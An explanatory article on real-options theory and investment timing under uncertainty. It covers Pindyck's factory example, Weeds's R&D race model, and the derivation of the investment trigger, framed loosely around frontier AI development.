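# When to invest under uncertainty, and why rivals in a research race may hold back: real-options models and the timing of frontier AI development

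## The question of when to invest, and the terms it is put in

Real-options theory is the part of economics and finance that deals with the timing of investments a firm cannot undo, such as building a factory, drilling an oil field or starting a research project. The firm can usually wait and decide later. In the late 1970s economists began to treat such an opportunity as an option, comparable to an option on shares, and in the 1990s several of them extended the models to include a competitor who might move first. Companies developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, now face the same question of timing, since they spend very large sums on research that a rival may finish before them.

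### The ordinary rule, and a factory that breaks it

Business schools teach that a firm should invest in a project whenever its net present value (NPV) is positive. NPV is the project's expected future returns, discounted to today, minus its cost. Returns are discounted because money earns interest, so at a rate of 10 percent, a payment of 110 next year is worth 100 now. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, called the rule incorrect for investments that a firm can postpone but not reverse, and argued this with a simple example of a factory.

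Siddiqui's lecture slides on energy finance, *TIØ 1*, use the same factory with these numbers. The factory costs 1,600, can be built instantly, costs nothing to run and makes one unit of its product a year forever. The unit sells for 200 this year. Next year the price changes to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and then stays there. The discount rate is 10 percent.

The average of 300 and 100 is 200, so a firm that builds now expects 200 immediately and 200 every year after that. A yearly payment that starts next year and never stops is worth the payment divided by the discount rate, so the later payments are worth 2,000. With the first 200, the factory is worth 2,200. It costs 1,600, so its NPV is 600, and under the rule the firm builds.

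Suppose the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price goes up. Half the time, it spends 1,600 next year, which is about 1,455 in today's money, and gets 300 a year for ever, which is worth 3,000 today. That is a gain of about 1,545. The other half of the time, it spends and earns nothing, so the expected value of waiting is half of 1,545, or about 773. Pindyck's own version halves every price and cost, which gives 300 for building now and 386 for waiting.

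| | Price rises to 300 | Price falls to 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,600 | −400 | 600 |
| Wait a year, build only at 300 | 1,545 | 0 | 773 |

As the columns show, the gain from waiting comes from avoiding a loss of 400 if the price falls. If the price rises, the firm that waited is worse off by about 55, because it missed a sale of 200 and saved only 145 by paying for the factory a year later. Raising the good price from 300 to 400 would add the same amount to the value of both strategies, so the gap between them would not change. Siddiqui credits this "bad news principle", that firms wait because of the size of the possible fall, to a 1983 paper by Ben Bernanke.

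The difference between 773 and 600, about 173, is the option value of waiting, which a firm gives up when it invests now instead of deciding later with better information. Pindyck also does the calculation another way, counting the full value of the investment opportunity, 773, as a cost of investing now. Building the factory now then costs 1,600 plus 773, or 2,373, which is more than the 2,200 it is worth, so waiting is still the better choice.

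The ordinary rule fails in this example because the firm cannot recover its investment, the future price is uncertain, and the firm can wait. If any one of these conditions were absent, the rule would hold. If the firm could sell the factory back for its full price after a bad year, building now would be worth about 827, more than waiting. If the price were certain to stay at 200, a year's delay would reduce the value of investing from 600 to 545. If the firm had to build today or never, it would compare 600 with nothing and build. Siddiqui calculates that even with all three conditions present, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than about 1,283, because the missed year of sales then outweighs the protection against a fall in price.

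The firm in this example does better by waiting even though it has no dislike of risk. Pindyck checks this by letting the firm insure itself. In Siddiqui's numbers, the firm could build now and sell eleven units of the product in advance at 200 each, so that a gain on the contract exactly offsets any fall in the factory's value. The insured project is worth 600 for certain, which is still less than the 773 from waiting.

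Irreversible investment, meaning spending that a firm cannot recover if a project turns out badly, is common. A steel plant can only make steel, so its only possible buyers are other steel companies, which do not want it when the steel industry is doing badly. Advertising for one firm's brand is of no use to other firms. Even office computers and trucks, which any firm could use, resell for far less than they cost, partly because buyers suspect that the ones for sale are the bad ones. Pindyck also counts the costs of hiring, training and firing staff as irreversible.

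### The likeness to a share option, and where it stops

A call option on a share gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. A firm that can build the factory holds a similar option. The 1,600 is the exercise price, the finished factory is the share, and building uses up the option. Trigeorgis, in *Real Options*, gives the example of an oil company with a one-year lease on undeveloped land. The company drills if oil prices rise enough and lets the lease expire if they do not. It should drill early only if the oil is worth a good deal more than the drilling costs. Unlike the oil company, firms rarely buy such options outright. Pindyck (1986), in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, traced most of them to expertise, reputation and market position that a firm has built up over years.

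The comparison with a call option also explains why a firm ever stops waiting. A share's dividends go to its owner, not to someone who holds an option on it. If the share pays no dividend, the holder of a call has no reason to exercise it before it expires. An investment option generally has no expiry date, so a firm that lost nothing by waiting would never invest, however good the project became. In the factory example, the dividend the firm gives up by waiting is the first year's sale of 200.

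The method traders use to price options also works for the factory. Next year the right to build will be worth 1,700 if the price is 300 (a factory worth 3,300, less its cost) and nothing if the price is 100. The firm can cancel out that difference by selling 8.5 units of the product short, which means borrowing them, selling them today and buying them back next year to return. The right to build and this debt will then be worth −850 together at either price. The firm also pays the lender 20 a unit for the year, because nobody would hold a product with no expected price growth for less. A riskless position has to earn the riskless 10 percent, so the right to build must be worth 773 today, the same figure as before.

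The method depends on being able to trade the product, or something whose price moves exactly with it. Pindyck concedes that this may be impossible for a new product unrelated to anything on the market. The firm can still compare its strategies directly, as in the table, but it has to choose a discount rate, and he notes that theory then gives no correct one. Research towards something nobody has yet sold looks like a clear example, so the models' exact numbers deserve less trust there than the direction of the effects.

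A second difference, more important for what follows, is that a share option is a contract that no other trader can use up. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, points out that most real options come with no such guarantee. A patent, an oil lease or, in effect, a natural monopoly protects its owner, but without such protection a competitor may take the opportunity while the firm waits. Weeds begins with the harshest case, in which two identical firms can invest and the first to do so gets everything. Each wants to invest just before the other, which moves investment earlier until the project is barely profitable. This eliminates the value of waiting, so the ordinary NPV rule is correct in this case.

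### A moving prize, an uncertain discovery and a rival

Few races are that harsh, partly because the firm that starts research first may not finish first. In Weeds's model, which much of the later work builds on, two identical firms can each pay a fixed sum to start a research project aimed at the same patent, which goes entirely to the winner.

The prize, written X, is the value of the patent. It changes continuously and randomly, in proportion to its size, around a steady average growth rate. Everyone can see its current value, but its future value is unknown. Volatility, written σ, measures the size of its proportional fluctuations per year, so a σ of 0.2 means yearly swings of around 20 percent. Pindyck regarded 20 to 30 percent as conservative for many projects. Because X keeps changing, a firm plans around a trigger, the value of X at which it becomes best to invest. For a firm with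 no rival, higher volatility raises the trigger.

Whether the research will succeed is also uncertain. Each active project has a discovery rate, h, which is the chance per year that it succeeds. Weeds keeps h constant. If h is 0.2, a project takes five years on average, and one that has found nothing in four years has the same prospects as on its first day. A constant rate is a strong simplification, since real researchers learn from failure, but it lets a single number represent how much a head start is worth. The two uncertainties have opposite effects on timing. A firm can learn about the value of the prize by watching the market, which is a reason to wait. But it can only find out whether the research works by doing it, and in each year it waits, an active rival may finish.

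The leader is the firm that invests first, and the follower is the firm that invests second. The firms' own choices determine which takes each role. If the leader has found nothing by the time the follower invests, the two are equally likely to win from then on.

With two firms, each firm's best date to invest depends on what the other will do. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither firm would gain by changing its plan if the other kept to its own. Both firms may be worse off in an equilibrium than they would be under some other pair of plans, and the same race can have more than one equilibrium.

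### Two literatures that met in the 1990s

The idea that irreversibility is a reason to wait first came from work on public decisions. In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that a planner who expects to learn more has an extra reason to leave land undeveloped, since nobody can restore it afterwards. Claude Henry published a paper on what he called the "irreversibility effect" the same year. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, applied the idea to a firm whose project changes in value continuously. Their simulations caught economists' attention by showing that, for reasonable parameter values, the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought this work together and became the standard textbook. Meanwhile, other economists were studying patent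 races. Glenn Loury in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, modelled several firms competing to make a discovery that depends on chance, but they fixed the value of the prize, so firms had nothing to learn by waiting. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in 1985 analysed the contest to adopt a new technology first, again without uncertainty about its value. Economists combined the two lines of work in the 1990s, when Frank Smets studied two firms deciding whether to enter a market with random demand, Steven Grenadier did the same for property developers, and Bart Lambrecht and William Perraudin studied rivals who do not know each other's costs. Weeds then combined chance discovery with a prize whose value changes over time in one model.

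In that model, two firms that could each start the same research project may end up in preemption, where each invests earlier than it would like so that its rival does not invest first. One firm leads, the other follows some time later, and both do worse than if they had held off. The firms may instead settle into joint delay, an equilibrium in which both wait for the same late trigger. They do so without any agreement, because each expects that investing first would start the race and bring a quick response from its rival. Both outcomes are compared with the cooperative plan, the pair of investment dates that maximises the two firms' combined value. Under that plan, one firm starts fairly early and the other joins only once the prize has grown a good deal further. Weeds finds that the first project starts later under joint delay than under the cooperative plan. Rivals would struggle to carry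 out this plan by themselves, because they would have to agree on which of them goes second and how much the other should pay to go first.

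## Deciding whether waiting has any value

Real-options formulas give a waiting time for almost any project, including one where the firm has nothing to gain by waiting. The factory example depended on three conditions: the firm could not recover its money, it would learn something useful within the year, and it could still build afterwards. A firm can check these conditions, and the cost of delay, before computing a waiting time.

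### Four checks

A cost is sunk if the firm cannot get the money back. The resale price that matters is the one after bad news, such as a slump in which nobody wants the steel plant. Waiting can be worthwhile even when the firm could recover part of the cost. In Siddiqui's version of the factory example, the factory costs 1,600, and building now and selling it if the product's price falls beats waiting only if the factory then sells for more than 1,480. A firm that could recover 90 percent of its money would still do better to wait.

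The firm should also be able to say what it expects to learn by waiting, and to learn it without spending anything. An oil company that waits a year will learn next year's oil price, but it will not learn how much oil lies under its land unless somebody drills there or a rival's well next door gives a clue.

A firm can most easily judge how long an opportunity will last when a contract sets an end date. The oil company in Trigeorgis's example has a one-year lease, so it can gain at most a year of new information by waiting. Most opportunities have no such date, so the firm has to guess how long its position would last if it did nothing, and a competitor can make that guess badly wrong.

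The last check is how much a year's delay costs. In his 1986 paper, Pindyck measures this as the gap between the return investors require on an asset of that risk and the growth rate they expect in its value. If investors require 8 percent and the value grows by 3 percent, waiting costs about 5 percent of the value each year. As the gap shrinks towards zero, the investment trigger in his model rises without limit. If a firm calculates that it should wait forever, it has most likely left out some cost of delay, such as the lost years of a patent.

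### Learning by waiting and learning by working

The second check needs more care than the others, especially for research. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguished two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost and gave a small example of each. Both examples leave out interest and have an expected cost of 3.

In one example the project pays 3.2 for certain. It costs 3 today, and next year it will cost either 2 or 4, with equal chances, because wages, materials or regulations will have changed. Investing now earns 0.2. A firm that waits, and invests only if the cost falls, has a 50% chance of earning 1.2, which is worth 0.6, so it should wait.

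In the other example, the project pays 2.8. The firm spends 1 on a first phase, which has a half chance of finishing the job. Otherwise, the firm finds that it needs a second phase costing 4. The ordinary NPV is −0.2, so the usual rule is to reject the project. But the firm can give up after the first phase, and it would do so if it needed the second, which costs more than the project pays. The firm is therefore paying 1 for a half chance of 2.8, an expected net gain of 0.4, so it should start. It would learn nothing by waiting, because the only way to find out whether the job needs a second phase is to do the first.

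In Pindyck's terms, the first example involves input cost uncertainty and the second involves technical uncertainty. The value of a prize, like the price of inputs, changes whether or not the firm is working, so the firm can learn about it without starting work, which favours delay. Uncertainty about whether a line of research will succeed, and how much effort it will take, is mostly technical, which favours an early start.

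The two effects differ a good deal in size. Pindyck calculated the highest expected cost at which a firm should start a project that pays 10 on completion, if the firm can spend at most 2 a year and the interest rate is 5 percent.

| | Input costs steady | Input costs swing by 20% a year | Input costs swing by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technical uncertainty | 8.9 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Very high technical uncertainty | 13.8 | 7.6 | 3.4 |

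In the bottom row, the standard deviation of the project's total cost equals its expected cost, and it takes about that much technical uncertainty to raise the limit by half. Pindyck thought 25 to 50 percent of expected cost was more usual. With steady input costs, that raises the limit only to between about 9.5 and 10.9, though towards the upper end the firm should start a project that it expects to cost more than it pays. Yearly swings of 20 percent in input costs, by contrast, cut the limit almost in half. Pindyck expected technical uncertainty to outweigh input-cost uncertainty only for investments like research programmes.

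The decision to build an American nuclear plant involved both effects. At the end of 1982, a kilowatt of finished capacity was worth about $2,000, and the average plant was expected to cost $1,435 per kilowatt. Pindyck calculated that, with no uncertainty, a utility should have built at any expected cost below $1,550. Technical uncertainty alone raised that limit to between $1,609 and $1,881. But regulators kept changing the requirements, and once he allowed for yearly cost swings of even 7 percent, the limit fell below $1,300 and the average plant was no longer worth starting. With swings of 20 percent, it fell below $900, which would have justified stopping plants that were 40 percent complete. Utilities did cancel several partly built plants in those years.

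Uncertainty about benefits, like uncertainty about cost, can favour starting over waiting. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) studies projects whose benefits become clearer only as the firm pays for each stage. One example is a seismic test before drilling for oil. The test does not change how much oil there is, but it costs much less than an oil rig and the company learns a lot from it, so it can be worth buying even when drilling looks unprofitable on average.

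Roberts and Weitzman derived a rule for when a firm should continue a research project. Suppose the remaining work has an expected cost of 10, and the eventual benefit is uncertain with a standard deviation of 10. Under their rule, the firm should continue as long as the expected benefit is above about 3. If the standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost, the firm should continue even when the expected benefit is zero, because it can stop before completion if the results turn out badly and so avoid the bad outcomes that pull the average down. The exact figures depend on an assumption that uncertainty falls in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman chose this assumption partly for convenience, and the two economists they cite disagreed about whether uncertainty falls faster or slower than that.

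A firm can start research early without committing early to what the research produces. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (Balmaceda, 2025) models a firm that has an idea that may be good or bad and pays a running cost to collect evidence. The firm adopts the idea once it is confident enough that the idea is good, drops it once it is confident enough that it is bad, and keeps researching in between. Adoption is irreversible, so the firm delays it to learn more, but it learns only because it has started the research. Weeds's race has a constant discovery rate, which leaves out this kind of learning, and each firm pays the whole cost at the start, so no firm in her model has a reason to run a pilot.

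### Long construction times

Suppose a plant takes eight years to build. A firm that waits a year to start building loses the plant's first year of sales, eight years from now. The plant costs 150 a year to run, and the price that year is equally likely to be 300 or 100. The firm would run the plant at 300 and shut it at 100, earning 75 on average. If the price were certain to be 200, it would earn 50. More uncertainty therefore makes the lost year more valuable. If the plant took no time to build, the firm would lose the current year's sales instead. It already knows this year's price, so uncertainty would not raise the cost of delay in this way.

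In *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay*, a long construction period also gives the firm the option to abandon the project before it is finished, which limits the loss if prices fall.

Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modeled a firm like an electric utility, which pays a penalty whenever it cannot meet demand. When new capacity took one year to build, more uncertainty made the firm invest later, as in the standard theory. When it took eight years, uncertainty mattered much less, and for plausible numbers it made the firm invest slightly earlier, in smaller plants. They note that a 1996 model by Bar-Ilan and William Strange had reached a similar result about timing. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked that 1996 model and found that with a long enough construction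 delay, some uncertainty encourages investment but a great deal discourages it.

Slow construction does not always favor starting early. In 1987 Pindyck and Saman Majd studied a firm with a limit on its yearly spending, and by Pindyck's account their results resembled the usual ones, in which a project must be worth about twice its cost before the firm invests. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, help to explain the disagreement. They describe the conventional result as being that longer delays and greater uncertainty both raise the value at which a firm should invest, and find that this fails if the project is sufficiently reversible or its value is growing fast enough. So a long building time is a reason to start early mainly for a firm that could get out without losing much, or that expects the project's value to grow strongly.

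### Investments that open later ones

Some projects are worth doing because of what they make possible. Trigeorgis describes an oil company whose new refining process has worked in a pilot plant. The first full-size refinery may look like a loss, but if the process succeeds, the company can build more refineries and perhaps sell new by-products. He calls this opportunity a growth option. The company gets it by building the first refinery, and uncertainty makes the option more valuable.

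In Siddiqui's factory example, the right to build next year, once the price is known, is worth 773 today. If a firm can get that right only by first opening a small plant that loses 900, the plant is not worth opening. But if next year's price could be 400 or 0, rather than 300 or 100, the right would be worth 1,273 and the plant would be worth opening, although the average price is the same. In this case, more uncertainty leads the firm to spend sooner.

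The argument works only if the firm would lose the later opportunities by holding back. If it could open the small plant next year and still have the same choices, it should compare opening now with opening then in the ordinary way. Future opportunities do appear to make up much of what investors pay for. Pindyck cites estimates by Carl Kester for 15 firms in 1984, in which existing plant and equipment accounted for half or less of most firms' market value, and for only a fifth to a third in electronics and computers. These estimates do not show that loss-making early projects created those opportunities, and a manager can always defend a weak project by citing unnamed future opportunities.

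### Stages and pilots

When a firm pays for a project in stages and can stop after any of them, it risks only the next payment. Paying for each stage buys the option to continue to the next. Trigeorgis considers this especially valuable in drug development, large construction projects and venture capital.

A pilot study is the simplest case. In the factory example, suppose the price is certain to stay at 200, but the process has a one-half chance of working at full scale. The factory is worth 2,200 if the process works and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected value is 1,100. It costs 1,600, so the NPV is −500.

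Now suppose the firm can spend 150 on a pilot plant that shows, after a year, whether the process works. Half the time it does, and the firm builds the factory and gains 600, which is worth 545 today. Half of 545 is 273, so after paying for the pilot the plan is worth 123. Waiting a year without the pilot is worth nothing, since the chance that the process works would still be one half.

The answer depends heavily on the pilot's accuracy. If the pilot passes one in ten of the processes that would fail, the plan is worth only 50, because the firm will sometimes build a useless factory. If it passes one in five, the plan loses 23 and the firm should drop it.

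In *A model of sequential investment*, a project has two stages that each take time, and the firm can pause between them at no cost. If the delays are long enough and prices are very uncertain, the firm should start the first stage at a lower price than it would need to start the second, which the paper calls "exploratory" investment.

### Common mistakes

The most basic mistake is to treat any uncertainty as a reason to wait. A drug company that does not know whether a compound works will not know next year either, unless someone tests it. The word "option" adds to the confusion, because a valuable option can sound like a reason to wait. Pindyck points out that technical uncertainty and input cost uncertainty both make an investment opportunity more valuable, but technical uncertainty is a reason to start and input cost uncertainty is a reason to hold off. A firm with a valuable option therefore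 still has to ask what that value depends on.

More uncertainty does not always reduce investment, even where waiting has value. Wong (2020), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model*, notes that Sudipto Sarkar showed this for the standard model in 2000. Higher volatility raises the trigger, but it also makes the project's value fluctuate more, so the value may reach the higher trigger sooner.

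Firms can also go wrong by calculating the effect of each kind of uncertainty separately and combining the results. For the nuclear plants, Pindyck found that in one case this gave a cost limit of about $1,518 per kilowatt, when the correct limit was $1,293. A firm using the higher limit would wrongly invest in the average plant, at $1,435.

Finally, a firm may not be able or willing to stop between the planned stages of a project. Pindyck's nuclear figures assume that a utility could stop building at no cost and start again later. If stopping means paying off contractors and losing engineers, or if managers will not cancel a project they have already spent money on, starting commits the firm to much more than the first payment, and the case for starting early is weaker than it would be under Pindyck's assumption.

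## Computing the investment trigger for a firm with no rival

In the factory example the price moved only once, so the firm just had to compare building now with building a year later. Most prices keep moving, so a firm that waits a year faces the same choice again and needs a rule that covers every date. In the standard model, that rule is a trigger. McDonald and Siegel found a formula for it, and later models of rival firms, including the one by Weeds, start from the same calculation.

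### A project whose value keeps moving

Let V be what the finished project would be worth today and K what it costs. K is fixed, the firm can pay it at any time, and it cannot get the money back. V follows a process called geometric Brownian motion:

dV = μV dt + σV dW

Here dV is the change in V over a very short time dt. The drift, μ, is the average growth rate per year, and σ is the volatility. The random shock dW averages zero and has a typical size of the square root of dt. Both the average growth and the random change are proportional to V, so a project worth 200 swings by twice as much money as one worth 100, and V never falls below zero.

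The shocks are independent, so only today's V helps the firm predict tomorrow's. The opportunity also has no expiry date, so the firm faces the same problem whenever V returns to a given level. The best plan is therefore to invest the first time V reaches a fixed trigger, V*. If the opportunity ends on a known date, as an oil lease does, the trigger depends on the date and equals K on the last day. McDonald and Siegel note that this case usually has no exact formula, so a firm has to compute the triggers numerically, working back from the last day.

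### What the right to invest earns while the firm waits

Let F(V) be the value of the right to invest. This right pays nothing while the firm waits, so its whole return has to come from a rise in F. If the firm does not mind risk and discounts at a rate r, F has to rise by an average of rF a year. In symbols:

½σ²V²F″ + μVF′ − rF = 0

F′ is the slope of F, the amount F rises per unit rise in V, and F″ is how fast that slope changes. The first term is the gain from volatility, which exists because F is curved. It comes from Itô's lemma, a rule of calculus for random processes. The second term is the gain from the average growth in V.

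A numerical example shows how fluctuations in V can produce a gain. Suppose the project costs 100, r is 4 percent, μ is zero and σ is 0.2. When V is 150, the right to invest is worth 56.25. Now let V rise or fall by 20 percent over a year, with equal chances. The right is worth 81 if V rises to 180 and 36 if V falls to 120, so its average value is 58.50. That is exactly 4 percent more than 56.25, a return equal to the interest rate. V does not grow on average, but the rise adds 24.75 to the value of the right and the fall takes away only 20.25. The firm earns this return because it has the right to invest but no obligation to.

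To solve the equation, try F = AV^β, where A and β are constants. The powers of V cancel, which leaves

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0

This quadratic has one positive root and one negative root. Raised to a negative power, V would make F enormous as V approached zero, but the right to buy a worthless project is worth nothing. That rules out the negative root. The positive root is

β = ½ − μ/σ² + √[(½ − μ/σ²)² + 2r/σ²]

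and it is greater than 1 whenever μ is below r. Two numbers are still unknown, A and V*, so the firm needs two more conditions.

### The two conditions at the trigger

The first condition, value matching, is F(V*) = V* − K. When V reaches the trigger V*, the firm gives up the right to invest, pays K and receives a project worth V*, so the right must be worth exactly V* − K at that moment. Weeds derives the condition by arbitrage, since any gap between the two values would allow a riskless profit.

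Value matching holds even for a badly chosen trigger. If a firm has decided to invest at 150, its right to invest is worth exactly 50 when V reaches 150. Smooth pasting, the condition F′(V*) = 1, selects the best trigger. It requires F to have the same slope as the line V − K where the two meet.

To see why, suppose that the firm in the same example invests at 150. Just below 150, its right to invest loses only 0.67 when V falls by 1, whereas above 150 the project gains 1 when V rises by 1. The firm therefore gains on average by waiting a moment to see which way V moves. The delay costs some interest, but the interest is proportional to the length of the delay, while the typical move in V is proportional to its square root. Over a very short delay the interest is therefore tiny compared with the typical move, so investing at 150 is too early.

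Suppose instead that the firm plans to invest at 250. When V is 240, the plan is worth 138.24, but investing at once would gain 140, so the firm has waited too long. Neither problem arises if the slopes are equal at the trigger.

Since F = AV^β, its slope is βF/V. Setting the slope to 1 and F to V* − K gives V* = β(V* − K), or

V* = K × β/(β − 1)

The same rule has a simpler derivation that leaves out the value of the option. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, weigh the larger net gain, V* − K, from a higher trigger against the longer wait for it. With geometric Brownian motion, raising the trigger by 1 percent lowers the present value of each unit of money received when the firm invests by β percent.

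Suppose β is 2 and the investment costs 100. Raising the trigger from 150 to 151.5 increases the gain from 50 to 51.5, or 3 percent, while the extra delay loses 2 percent, so the firm should raise it. At 200, a 1 percent increase in the trigger raises the gain by 2 percent, which the loss from delay cancels, so 200 is the best trigger. At 250, the same increase raises the gain by only 1.7 percent, so the trigger is too high. Dixit and colleagues compare this to a monopolist's choice of price, where a higher price earns more on each sale but reduces the number of sales.

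### How large the trigger is

With r = 0.04, μ = 0 and σ = 0.2, the quadratic becomes β(β − 1) = 2, so β = 2 and the firm should invest when the project is worth twice its cost. Ha-Duong and Morel (2003) note in *The real option with absorbing barrier* that Dixit and Pindyck chose these values in their textbook as sensible orders of magnitude. If σ is 0.5 instead, β falls to 1.255 and the trigger rises to about 4.9 times the cost.

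Under the ordinary NPV rule, the firm would invest once V reaches 100 in both cases. At that point, the project's NPV is zero, but the right to invest in it is worth 25 when σ is 0.2 and about 53 when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.2, the option value of waiting falls from 25 at V = 100 to 6.25 at V = 150 and zero at V = 200.

McDonald and Siegel simulated the trigger for a range of inputs. Their results, as multiples of the cost, include these:

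| Volatility (σ) | r = 2%, no growth | r = 5%, no growth | r = 5%, value falling 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| 0.20 | 2.62 | 1.86 | 1.32 |
| 0.32 | 4.27 | 2.62 | 1.71 |
| 0.55 | 9.39 | 4.79 | 2.82 |

The well-known result that a firm should wait until a project is worth twice its cost is one cell of this table. It holds whenever μ is zero and σ² equals r. The last column is perhaps more surprising. At σ = 0.2, the firm should still wait until the project is worth about a third more than its cost, even though it expects the project to lose value every year. If the expected fall is 25 percent a year and the interest rate is 2 percent, the trigger at that volatility is still 8 percent above the cost.

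A research project needs one more step, because the firm sees the value of the prize, X, and not the value of the project. In Weeds's model, a firm that has paid K has a discovery rate of h, and its project is worth hX/(r + h − μ). If h is 0.2, r is 4 percent and μ is zero, each 100 of prize is worth about 83 to the firm today, since it expects to wait five years to win it. The trigger for the prize is then

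X* = K × β/(β − 1) × (r + h − μ)/h

which comes to 2.4 times the cost when σ is 0.2. If h were 0.1, it would be 2.8 times. The discovery rate does not affect β. Uncertainty about whether the research will succeed makes the project worth less, so the prize has to be larger, but it gives a firm with no rival no further reason to wait.

### Choosing the inputs

Volatility is the easiest input to estimate. If the product or the shares of a similar business trade on a market, a few years of weekly prices are enough to measure it fairly well. McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the American stock market at 0.2. A single project should usually be more volatile, because a market index averages over many companies.

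The formula uses the volatility of the project's value, which can differ greatly from that of the product's price. McDonald and Siegel calculated the difference for a firm that hires more workers when its price is high. If a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by two thirds of a percent, and the firm is too small to affect the market price, price volatility of 5 percent a year produces volatility of 15 percent in the project's value. If the firm instead faces a demand curve with an elasticity of 1, so that a 1 percent price rise cuts its sales by 1 percent, demand volatility of 5 percent produces the same volatility in the project's value.

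If the cost also fluctuates, the firm should base its decision on the ratio of V to K, and the trigger depends on the volatility of that ratio. If value and cost each have a volatility of 0.2, neither grows on average and they move independently, the trigger rises from 2 to 2.62 times the cost. If their correlation is one half, the trigger is 2 again. If they always move together, the ratio never changes and the firm learns nothing by waiting.

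Growth is much harder to estimate than volatility. Ten years of data on a project with a volatility of 0.2 leave an uncertainty of about 6 percentage points around its average growth rate, however often the firm records the price. The trigger is very sensitive to this number, as these calculations show for r = 4 percent:

| Expected growth (μ) | Trigger with no uncertainty | Trigger with σ = 0.2 |
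|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 2.46 |
| 2% | 2.00 | 3.41 |
| 3% | 4.00 | 6.37 |
| 3.5% | 8.00 | 12.35 |

The middle column shows that growth is a reason to wait even when the firm knows the future exactly. Suppose V is certain to grow by 2 percent a year. Delaying for a year saves 4 percent interest on K and costs 2 percent of V, the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate. The firm should wait until the saving equals the cost, which happens when V is twice K. So a high trigger does not by itself show that uncertainty matters much.

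As μ gets close to r, the firm loses almost nothing by waiting, β approaches 1, and the trigger rises without limit. The formula therefore works only when μ is below r. If a firm estimates that μ is at or above r, it has probably extrapolated too far from a few good years.

Instead of estimating growth, most firms can estimate the cost of waiting directly, as the profit they would lose by waiting a year divided by the project's value. The formula so far has assumed that the firm does not mind risk, but investors usually require a higher return on a risky project. McDonald and Siegel show that the formula still works for such a project if r is the riskless interest rate and μ is that rate minus the cost of waiting.

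If investors require an 8 percent return on a project whose value grows by 3 percent a year, waiting costs 5 percent a year. With a riskless rate of 4 percent, the firm should set μ to −1 percent, the riskless rate minus the cost of waiting. When σ is 0.2, the trigger is then 1.74 times the investment cost. Using the actual growth rate of 3 percent with the riskless rate would raise the trigger to 6.4 times the cost, and the firm might never invest.

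The effect of a higher interest rate on the trigger depends on what else changes with it. If the project's growth stays at zero, raising the riskless rate from 4 to 12 percent lowers the trigger from 2 to 1.5 times the cost, because delay becomes more expensive. If the cost of waiting stays at 4 percent while the riskless rate rises to 8 percent, the trigger rises to 2.8 times the cost. The second case matches the usual treatment of share options, which holds the dividend fixed when interest rates rise. McDonald and Siegel thought it less interesting for investment, since a project need not grow faster when interest rates rise.

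### A higher trigger is not always a later date

With growth and the discount rate fixed, more volatility always raises the trigger, though V may still reach it sooner. Sarkar (2000), in *On the investment–uncertainty relationship in a real options model*, found that more uncertainty can, on net, increase the probability that the firm invests within a set period.

Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 80 today, with r at 4 percent and no growth. If σ were zero, its value would stay at 80 and the firm would never invest.

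| Volatility (σ) | Trigger | Chance of investing within 10 years | Chance of ever investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 142 | 5% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 9% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 276 | 10% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 492 | 8% | 16% |

The trigger rises with each row of the table, while the chance of investing within ten years rises and then falls, and the chance of ever investing falls throughout. When μ is below σ²/2, Ha-Duong and Morel give the chance of ever investing as V/V* raised to the power 1 − 2μ/σ², which is V/V* when there is no growth. So whether uncertainty delays investment can depend on the length of the period considered.

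The average waiting time is not a much better measure, because it is finite only when μ is larger than σ²/2. It then equals ln(V*/V) divided by μ − σ²/2. The formula subtracts σ²/2 because a value that rises by 20 percent and then falls by 20 percent ends up 4 percent lower. With σ at 0.2, a project has to grow by more than 2 percent a year for the average to be finite. Below that, some projects never reach the trigger, so the average is infinite.

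Wong argues that volatility may lower the trigger. If a project's value tends to rise and fall with the stock market, more volatility makes the project riskier to hold, so investors require a higher return, which makes waiting less attractive. In one of his cases, the riskless rate is 10 percent and the project grows by 5 percent a year. By his formula, as σ rises from 0 to 0.13, the trigger falls from 2 times the investment cost to about 1.47 times, and it starts to rise again at higher values of σ.

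The effect on investment dates is smaller. Wong's project is initially worth a tenth of its cost, and the average wait before investing is about 60 years with no uncertainty, 57 when σ is 0.05, and 90 when σ is 0.2. So uncertainty shortens the wait only at volatilities well below those of most real projects.

Lund (2005), in *How to analyze the investment–uncertainty relationship in real option models?*, objects to two assumptions in this debate. A project can become more volatile without moving more closely with the market, in which case investors have no reason to require a higher return. Lund also considers the probability of investing a poor measure of investment. He still finds that uncertainty can have either effect overall, depending on the model. None of this matters much to a firm making its own decision, which only needs to know the trigger. It matters more to anyone trying to infer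 from the dates when firms invested whether they were waiting for the right reasons.

### Jumps, mean reversion and a choice of projects

Geometric Brownian motion rules out sudden changes in a project's value. McDonald and Siegel considered a project whose value might drop to zero at any moment, for example because another company has brought out a better product. If the chance of this per year is constant, the firm should add it to its discount rate and otherwise use the same formula. With r, μ and σ at 4 percent, zero and 0.2, an 8 percent chance per year lowers the trigger from 2 to 1.5 times the cost, because the firm may lose the opportunity by waiting.

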